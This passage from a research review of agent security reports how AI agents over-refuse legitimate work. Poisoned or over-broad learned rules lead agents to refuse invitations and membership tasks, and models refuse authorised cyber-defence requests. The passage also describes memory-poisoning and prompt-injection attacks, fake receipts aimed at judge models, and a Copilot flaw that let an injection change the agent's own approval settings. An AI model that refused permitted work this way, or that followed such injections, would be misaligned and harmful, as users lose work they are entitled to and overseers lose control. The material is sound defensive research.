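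Further poisoned episodes did no more damage than the first. The rule stayed in the store during later harmless use. The agent's success rate on legitimate tasks recovered to about 60–65%, but it still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

Some of that partial recovery could be chance. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, with no period of harmless use, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks (95% confidence interval 38–65%), compared with 36% (24–50%) in the first. Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in how the model service ran, which persisted even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable.

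Ten affected runs against none is strong evidence that the attack works in this setup. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 50 attempts are five tasks repeated ten times. The main experiments also cover only one defence and one kind of action. A rule learned from a fraudulent payment might not widen in the same way, and nobody has tried the attack on HARD or CAITLYN.

### Agents that resisted, and attacks that failed

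The attack can't start unless the agent follows the original injection. Noor and Jiang planted instructions to add a user in Slack and to add a payee in a banking environment, and tested each eight times per model. Nemotron followed 15 of the 16, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none, so SED had nothing harmful to learn from.

The paper also counts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among the resistant agents, but on weaker evidence. The model followed none of 16 injections in a different banking test, and the paper gives no Slack figure for it. These injections all used fixed text, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might eventually succeed. SED is also most useful to agents that follow injections, which are the agents exposed to this attack.

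With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, poisoning again led to refusals of legitimate requests, but the effect was weaker and varied more. The rule-writing model sometimes produced a suitably narrow rule.

Noor and Jiang also made five more direct attempts to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

| Target | What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rule writing | Getting the planted instruction copied into a stored rule | The model described the attack as something to prevent and didn't copy the instruction |
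| Retrieval | Adding other entries to push a useful rule out of the search results | The search ranks rules by relevance, so the useful one stayed near the top |
| Organisation | Adding related rules so that SED would combine them into an unsafe general rule | SED kept or strengthened the protective rule |
| Judge | Planting fake logs and receipts that reported harm | The judge relied on what the agent had done, and none of 10 fakes fooled it |
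| Judge | Splitting a harmful outcome into harmless-looking steps | The judge recognised the combined harm in all 3 cases |

The failure of the fake receipts is particularly good news because, if they had worked, an attacker could have poisoned SED even when the agent resisted every injection. But the tests are small, and their results depend on the choice of judge. Le and colleagues ran SED's agent and judge on the same base model, whereas in these tests a model that seems to resist injections judged one that doesn't. Nemotron might be easier to fool if it judged its own episodes. Noor and Jiang leave tests of other judges to future work.

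### Over-broad rules without an attacker

In harmless scenarios that Noor and Jiang set up, SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate work as harmful, including adding an internal colleague and summarising a restricted channel for someone authorised to read it. SED could then learn a rule against that work, even without an attack. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

Le and colleagues ran into the same problem in their own tests, and they warn in their ethics statement that a growing store could accumulate overly restrictive rules.

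Even correct refusals can have this effect when an agent learns from them. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save lessons from past tasks and retrieve them later. When the saved lessons included refusals of harmful requests, the agent became safer but completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

Saving only lessons from harmless tasks caused the opposite problem. A GPT-4o agent went from carrying out 37% of harmful browser tasks to 51%. When the same amount of other text was added to the prompt instead, the figure was 38%, so the lessons themselves were responsible for the rise. Zhao and colleagues explain that these lessons all describe how to get things done, and none describe when to stop. An agent seems to shift towards whatever kind of behaviour its store contains, which is a particular problem for SED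 because it stores only failures.

### Why screening incoming text isn't enough

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why screening what outsiders send doesn't fully protect agents that write and store their own material. The paper studied coding agents that write new tools by imitating ones in a shared library. An agent could imitate a malicious tool and save its own version under a name it chose. Defences that examined only what the attacker had submitted missed the new version, and deleting the original didn't necessarily end the problem.

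The same reasoning applies to SED. Alice's company could delete the outsider's email and block the sender, but the rule against invitations would remain. Searching the store for malicious content wouldn't find the rule, because it contains none and looks like sensible security advice.

Wang and colleagues tested a check of this kind against their own attack and four older ones. A model examined incoming messages and stored memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. This cut the success rates of the older attacks to below 15%, but reduced that of their own attack only from 59% to 40%. Each case in their attack was correct, and the harm came from generalising it. They conclude that a defence should check whether a lesson applies to other cases before storing it.

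### Two ways to narrow the rule

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies that act before SED stores a rule. The simpler one gives the rule writer a matched example, a legitimate request similar to the attack, so that it can identify how the two differ. They took this idea from Membrane, a defence that Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MEMBRANE*. In Noor and Jiang's test, a person had to choose the example.

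The other remedy, a broadness test, needs no chosen example:

1. A model reads the proposed rule and the attack, and writes eight legitimate requests of the same general kind, with new names and channels.
2. Program code checks whether the rule covers actions such as adding or inviting people without any condition on who asked or where the instruction came from. A model also judges whether the rule would reject any of the eight requests. Either result can mark the rule as too broad.
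3. If the rule is too broad, the rule writer must narrow it while keeping the protection against the original attack. It gets two attempts.
4. SED stores the narrowed rule if it still detects the attack and passes the test. If neither attempt succeeds, SED keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack.

Both remedies helped, and no injection succeeded under either. The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks each agent completed.

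| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness test | 88% | 60% |

The difference between the remedies on Nemotron is too small to show that either is better, and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b figures are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, they cover only the two tasks that this model reliably completes, with ten runs per condition. That would make 20 attempts, but 44% and 72% of 20 are not whole numbers, so part of that description must be wrong or incomplete.

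The broadness test did help with requests to add several people at once. Nemotron completed this task in 8 of 10 runs with the test and 3 of 10 with the matched example. A single example probably can't cover every kind of request the rules should allow, whereas the test's eight generated requests included bulk additions.

However, the test was well suited to this experiment. The generated requests were close to the tasks used for scoring, and covered adding one person, adding several, and inviting people from inside or outside the company. The model that wrote the requests never saw those tasks, but someone had to know which kinds of request to ask for. A company would need similar preparation for payments, file deletion and every other action its rules might restrict. Noor and Jiang also report no attack designed to get a broad rule past the test.

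### When the rule is right and the agent still refuses

Neither remedy restored the original success rate, and broad rules explain only part of the shortfall. In the ten Nemotron runs with the broadness test, 15 proposed rules already had a suitable condition, nine more were successfully narrowed because of the test, and one stayed broad. The agent still fell short on legitimate tasks in five of the ten runs. The remaining broad rule can explain only one of these, so in at least four runs the agent fell short even though every new rule had passed the test.

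Noor and Jiang found cases where a rule contained the right exception but the agent still refused a legitimate action that closely resembled the attack. They didn't establish why.

One likely reason is that the agent is bad at telling whether an instruction came from Alice or from a message it has read. A rule against membership changes from untrusted messages depends on this distinction. Nemotron obeyed nearly every planted instruction in the earlier test, so it evidently doesn't make the distinction reliably. A warning about membership changes may make it refuse when it is unsure. Alice's original request is harder still, because she asks for the invitation herself but the details are in Bob's email.

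The wording of a security rule may also make a model more likely to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations in which people asked models for help during an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the effect. A stored rule that describes an attack in detail could well have the same effect on a nearby legitimate request, though this study didn't test stored rules.

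The broadness test can't catch this problem because it examines the rule's text and asks a model what the rule would reject, without running the agent. Noor and Jiang suggest that future defences should also check how a new rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently. That would mean giving the agent a set of legitimate tasks with the rule in its prompt, which takes more computation but measures the rule's effect on behaviour directly.

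### Membrane and poisoned memory

Membrane includes exceptions in every stored entry from the start. It writes each entry from a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. The entry describes a type of attack, the conditions for blocking a request, and similar requests that the defence should allow. A guard model reads the relevant entries and decides whether to pass a request on to the agent.

When Choi and colleagues removed the pairing from the learning process, the share of harmless requests that Membrane refused rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. But pairing doesn't entirely prevent over-refusal. When Membrane kept learning from a stream of new attacks, its refusal rate on harmless requests rose in 11 of 12 tests, in one case from 5% to 17%.

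Choi and colleagues then tried to poison the store. One attacker could only give false feedback, such as labelling harmless requests as harmful, and had to rely on Membrane to write the entries. Another could write entries directly. The table shows how often Membrane refused harmless HarmBench requests when the attacker tried to cause refusals. Without poisoning, the rate was 10.8%.

| Attacker | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
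|---|---|---|
| False feedback only | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Direct write access | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Direct write access, with unvetted entries given a tenth of the normal weight | 10.0% | 10.8% |

When the same attackers tried to get harmful requests accepted, their success rate never exceeded 2.5%, even when they could write to the store, compared with 2.1% without poisoning. False feedback at the 20% level mainly did the opposite of what they wanted, raising refusals of harmless requests from 5.0% to 9.2%. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard treats stored entries as background information and still makes its own decision. In the SED results, too, poisoning harmed users far more than it weakened security.

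The SED and Membrane studies measured different things, so their poisoning results are not directly comparable. Membrane looks harder to poison, since one bad episode was enough to poison SED and false feedback at the 10% level had no effect on Membrane. But Membrane's poisoning tests used requests for harmful text, where a harmless counterpart is fairly easy to recognise. They didn't involve an agent whose legitimate action might be identical to the attacker's, as when Alice and the outsider both want someone added to a channel.

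Giving unvetted entries less weight worked because it effectively excluded them. Membrane ranks an entry m for a request x by

w × s(x, m), where s(x, m) = (1 + cos(φ(x), φ(m))) / 2

Here φ is a text encoder, as in SED, and w is the entry's weight. Two unrelated texts with a cosine of zero get s = 0.5. With w = 0.1, even a perfectly matching entry scores 0.1, so it ranks below vetted entries unrelated to the request. In the tests, the guard never received a poisoned entry at this weight.

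A legitimate lesson that nobody had vetted would have just as little influence. If Membrane treated everything it learned while running as unvetted, it would be safe from this kind of poisoning but would stop adapting to new attacks until someone approved its entries. Choi and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who both knows the guard's instructions and has access to the store. Such an attacker could write entries that list the harmful request among those allowed.

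## Checks that do not rely on the model that wrote the rule

Holding a learned rule until someone approves it helps only if the approver would notice what the rule's writer missed. Here, a check is independent of the writer if an input that misleads the writer doesn't cause the check to fail as well. Having a different program, company or person do the check doesn't guarantee this. If the outsider's email convinces Alice's assistant that an outside address belongs to the new colleague, a second model that reads the same email may well agree, and so may Alice.

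As in the earlier calculation of shared failure, the relevant number is a conditional probability:

P(check misses the bad rule | the writer was misled)

A check's independence from the model that wrote the rule depends largely on what the check reads and how much of that an attacker could have written. Even without an attacker, a check that uses a second model can repeat the first model's mistake, because both may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

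### A different model as reviewer

Another company's model can review the rule, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On a larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

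Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A buyer therefore can't always tell from the company name whether a reviewer model is independent.

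Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often newer models are wrong together. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for models that act as judges. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

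If two judges each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(second errs | first errs) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, a reviewer that is wrong 8% of the time overall would be wrong about 60% of the time when the first model is wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

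n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three frontier models are equivalent to about 1.4 judges. The table gives results for several panels on RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training.

| Panel | RewardBench: effective number | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective number | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% | 2.3 | 65% | 69.0% |
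| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| 6 frontier models | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% | 2.0 | 68% | 67.3% |
| All 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel much more independent, because the two groups shared few errors. The mixed panel also gave the best majority verdicts on the safety data, but the margin was small and the test used only 300 pairs. On RewardBench, the three strong models did better without the weak ones. A weak reviewer may be independent mainly because it makes many mistakes that the others don't.

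In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested something closer to reviewing a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

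Using a different type of model as the reviewer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made many of the same errors when grading work.

None of these tests included an attacker. An attacker who knows about both models can search for text that fools both, so the real rate of shared failure could be higher. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's verdicts get worse. A low correlation on ordinary examples is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewers would withstand an attack that targets some of them.

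### Showing the reviewer less

Xiang and colleagues propose limiting what the reviewer reads. Their approver is a model that receives a proposed change to the plan or policy in a structured form, without the emails or web pages that prompted it. In Alice's case, it might receive her request and a line like this:

add permission: invite *address*; source of address: email from Bob

If the outsider writes a long argument that the company's rule is obsolete, the approver never reads it. The approver decides only whether the change serves Alice's request.

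Xiang and colleagues want a model for this job because ordinary code can't assess relevance. In their example of a billing service that has moved, code can detect that the agent is trying to use a new address, but it can't determine whether the address is a sensible replacement or a risky new source of data.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest having the agent state each instruction it intends to follow. Software would then search for the instruction's words in the trusted and untrusted text to find out where it came from. A company could block every instruction from outside, ask the user about each one, or have the agent predict, before it opens a source, whether that source should contain instructions at all. This depends on the agent reporting its instructions faithfully, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could inject an instruction not to do so.

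A structured change can still contain an attacker's text, for example in a file name or a long email address. Removing the surrounding text also removes evidence. Without a record of whose email supplied an address, the approver can't distinguish Dora's invitation from the outsider's. Even with that record, its decision depends on the software having recorded the source correctly.

Xiang and colleagues report no experiments. The closest evidence comes from DRIFT's validator, which also doesn't read tool results. Adding it to a fixed plan more than doubled attack success, so even a reviewer that never reads the attacker's words can approve the wrong action.

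Another proposal is to have a model write a validator, a short program that checks one tool result. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue. The validator accepts a number only from the revenue cell of a table whose heading mentions that quarter, and records where on the page it found the number. Instructions hidden in the page's paragraphs do not affect the validator.

The validator checks a number's position and format but not whether the number is true, so an attacker who can edit the table can still make it accept a false number. A model can write the validator from the user's request alone if it guesses the page's layout correctly. If it has to read the page first, the hidden instructions can influence the validator too.

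### Rules that can only tighten

A system can also accept that some of its rules will be bad and limit the damage they can do. Let A₀ be the set of actions that people allow at the start, and let Rᵢ be the set that the i-th new rule allows. If the software permits only actions that every rule allows, then after n new rules the allowed set is

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each new rule gives Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∩ Rₙ₊₁, which is contained in Aₙ. The allowed set therefore never grows, and Aₙ ⊆ A₀ whatever the rules contain. If H is the set of harmful actions, then

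Aₙ ∩ H ⊆ A₀ ∩ H

When software combines rules by intersection, it allows an action only if both the old and new rules allow it. New rules therefore can't give the agent new powers, even if an attacker writes all of them. The worst rule an attacker could add would allow nothing, which would stop the agent from working. Progent's solver checks for the same property by comparing an old policy with a new one, whereas intersection guarantees it without a comparison.

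The argument applies only to rules that code enforces. Self-Evolving Defense puts its learned rules in the agent's prompt, where a badly worded exception could make the agent more permissive. The argument also fails if a model can delete or rewrite rules. Self-Evolving Defense, for example, rewrites a parent rule to cover a new group.

Even under these conditions, a bad rule can cause harm by changing which allowed action the agent chooses. For example, if a poisoned rule blocks sharing files through the company's drive, the agent might email the file instead, which was always allowed but is less secure.

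### Omnigent

Databricks' Omnigent, an open-source layer that adds policies to existing agents, largely follows this principle. Sinha and Zaharia explain in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks* that the agent has tools to browse and add policies, but none to edit or remove them. A person must approve each addition, and Omnigent blocks an action if any policy denies it.

The approval is more useful against rules that are too strict, like the rule against invitations that Noor and Jiang got a defence to learn, than against weaker ones. Sinha and Zaharia say it prevents the agent from adding a weaker rule, but such a rule would have no effect, since one denial is enough to block an action.

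In the demonstration, an agent reviews vendors. It reads a checklist and two documents, then emails a summary to the company's reviewers. Many people can edit the checklist, and an attacker has added a line asking for a copy to be sent to an outside "compliance archive". Without a policy, the agent sends confidential prices to the attacker.

The policy keeps a risk score for the session. Each document adds 30 points, and at 50 the software blocks the email tool. After two documents the score is 60, so the attack fails. The attacker's wording has no effect on the score, which depends only on what the agent has done.

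However, the score doesn't depend on who receives the email. The agent's normal job is to read the same documents and email a summary, so the policy would block that too. Sinha and Zaharia suggest asking a person to approve the email instead, but the defence then depends on whether that person notices the outside address. They report no test of how often the policy interrupts ordinary work.

Another post by Databricks describes a policy that tracks whether a session has involved private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A person defines these categories in the agent's configuration, so the agent can't reclassify a document to get around the policy.

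These checks don't help if the agent can change the software that enforces the rules. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a 2025 flaw in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let a prompt injection make the agent change its own approval settings.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks because it would be enforcing the rules on itself. They propose keeping the policies in a separate system that the agent can't reach, with software beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. The agent would start with no access. For each task, the separate system would grant it narrow permissions that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose.

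### When a task needs wider access

If a rule can only tighten, an agent that discovers a legitimate need for more access cannot get it. In Xiang and colleagues' example of the crashing service, if the starting set A₀ excludes the log that explains the crash, no later rule can let the agent read it.

The company could allow access to every log from the start, but this would enlarge A₀ and weaken the guarantee, or the agent could stop and ask someone. Alice's assistant has the same problem, since it can start with permission to invite either anyone or no one. ROPE avoids this in some cases by naming Bob as a source in advance.

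Permissions also have to change between tasks, as in the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues. If the system allows only what the policies of all tasks so far permit, the agent will soon be unable to do anything. The system could instead start each task with a new policy, but an injection from the first task may still be in the agent's context when the new permissions take effect. Clearing the context removes the injection but also everything useful the agent has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes the agent's total access.

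A system that stores rules needs a way to remove bad ones. If only people can delete them, an attacker who can add a harmful rule with one injection spends far less effort than the people who have to remove it.

### Proving that a policy is correct

A program verifier can prove that a policy has a certain property for every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write a policy as a Python function from a safety request in plain English. A model also writes formal conditions that the function must satisfy. Before the agent runs, VeriGuard refines them in three steps:

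1. A model lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible interpretation.
2. A model writes tests, and the system revises the policy until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
3. A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the policy satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

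The statement to prove has the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the inputs satisfy C_pre, the result of running policy p satisfies C_post. For Alice's company, C_post might require the address to contain the company's domain whenever the policy allows an invitation to a private channel.

A policy could satisfy this condition for every possible address and still have the same gap as Conseca's sample policy, which accepted outside addresses that contained the company's domain. Nagini would correctly prove that p satisfies C, but no verifier can prove from C alone that C is what the company wanted. A model wrote both from the same request, so the same misunderstanding can easily appear in both, and the proof would not detect it. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions, which few users could do.

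VeriGuard was tested with four models on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection and poisoned memory. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. A simpler defence, in which a model judged directly whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, 57% to 85% compared with 40% to 68% under the simpler defence.

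Formal verification made no measurable difference to security in tests of VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the first draft of the policy cut average attack success from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The attacks may have been too easy to show what verification contributes, because none of them was adapted to VeriGuard.

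A verified policy can still fail at run time, because a model extracts its inputs, such as the recipient's address, from the agent's text, which may include an injection. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text gives one recipient only by name, and the extractor supplies an email address that isn't in the text. If the extractor were misled into reporting Dora's address while the agent was inviting the outsider, the policy would approve the invitation.

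### Enforcing a fixed policy with FORGE

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, takes the arguments from the tool call itself. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One of them is

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

It blocks any message to an outside recipient that untrusted text may have influenced and that may contain secret data.

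To apply such rules, FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. "Tainted" and "secret" labels spread along the links. FORGE assumes that everything in a model's history influenced its next message, so it tends to block too much. In the vendor review, this rule would stop the email to the outside archive and allow the one to the company's reviewers, which Omnigent's risk score can't do.

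FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs. This holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph correctly records what happened. People set the policy before the agent starts, so an injection can't change it.

Palumbo and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover the policy's content. They sometimes use a model to translate English rules into Datalog, a step they say carries no formal guarantee. To catch mistakes, they check that every English requirement has a corresponding Datalog rule and that every Datalog rule has a basis in the English text. They describe reliably generating policies for individual tasks, which Conseca attempts, as an open problem.

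Their AgentDojo results show how much the content matters. All four versions in the table use GPT-4o and repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules about each action's source and target | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
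| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE enforced both of its policies the same way, and they were nearly equally secure, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under one as under the other. The simple tool filter let through more attacks than either policy but left the agent more useful. With FORGE's more permissive policy, only 0.2% of attacks had any effect, and those involved the agent's written reply, which FORGE didn't check.

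FORGE did better where an organisation already had clear rules. In simulated airline customer service, adding it raised the average share of completed tasks from 75% to 82%, because agents could correct themselves after FORGE blocked a mistake. In a multi-agent system that assesses drug side effects, agents were supposed to get approval before reading official drug labels. With only a prompt to guide them, they broke this rule 40 times in 15 runs, even though nobody was attacking them. With FORGE, they never broke it and still answered every question correctly.

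### Asking a person

Some requests have no correct policy until a person clarifies them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a summary of all "urgent" emails. "Urgent" could mean that an email has a deadline within a day or a particular label, and even a perfect model couldn't know which the user meant.

In another of their examples, a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report that includes a command to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. Running the script is relevant to the task, but the script could be malicious. The developer or the company should decide whether to take that risk.

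A human reviewer may not be an independent check either. Xiang and colleagues point out that human developers also follow harmful instructions they find online. In the vendor review, someone who reads that a copy must go to a compliance archive may believe it for the same reason the agent did. Human review is most useful when the reviewer can use information the attacker didn't supply. For example, Alice can phone Bob or look Dora up in the staff directory. An approval request should therefore show the actual recipient and the source of the address, since the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's.

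To keep approval requests from wearing people out, Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task and learning the user's preferences from earlier decisions. Saved preferences would reduce interruptions, but they would also give an attacker another policy memory to try to influence.

The security company Sangfor has people make a few decisions that affect many later cases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for updating a guardrail, a small model that screens customers' requests and answers. The system retrains this model instead of writing rules, but it also depends on choosing which failures to learn from.

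Sangfor's security team first confirms that a new jailbreak or a new kind of harmful content is getting past the guardrail, and provides at least 30 examples. Larger models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the guardrail. It deploys the new version automatically if it scores well on the new threat and hasn't become much worse on earlier ones. People step in again only if two attempts fail. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review, which may involve people, but don't describe it.

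The system takes about two hours of human work per new threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In the two months from April 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. When role-play jailbreaks appeared, the original guardrail caught nearly all of them but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. After retraining, it blocked under 2% of the harmless requests and still caught about 98% of the jailbreaks.

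The security team also decides what counts as harmful, which a model can't reliably infer from a failure. One of the new categories was help with gambling, the kind of gap that Ming and colleagues say a bank might report. Another was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, where what counts as misinformation depends heavily on who is judging.

Ming and colleagues say they kept the human confirmation because it makes the system hard to poison. They don't report a poisoning test, and confirmation alone wouldn't have stopped Noor and Jiang's attack. The email in that attack contained a real injection, so a careful reviewer would have confirmed it, and the model could still have learned a rule against all invitations. Sangfor's system guards against that mistake after the confirmation, with the harmless training examples and the test that each new version must pass.
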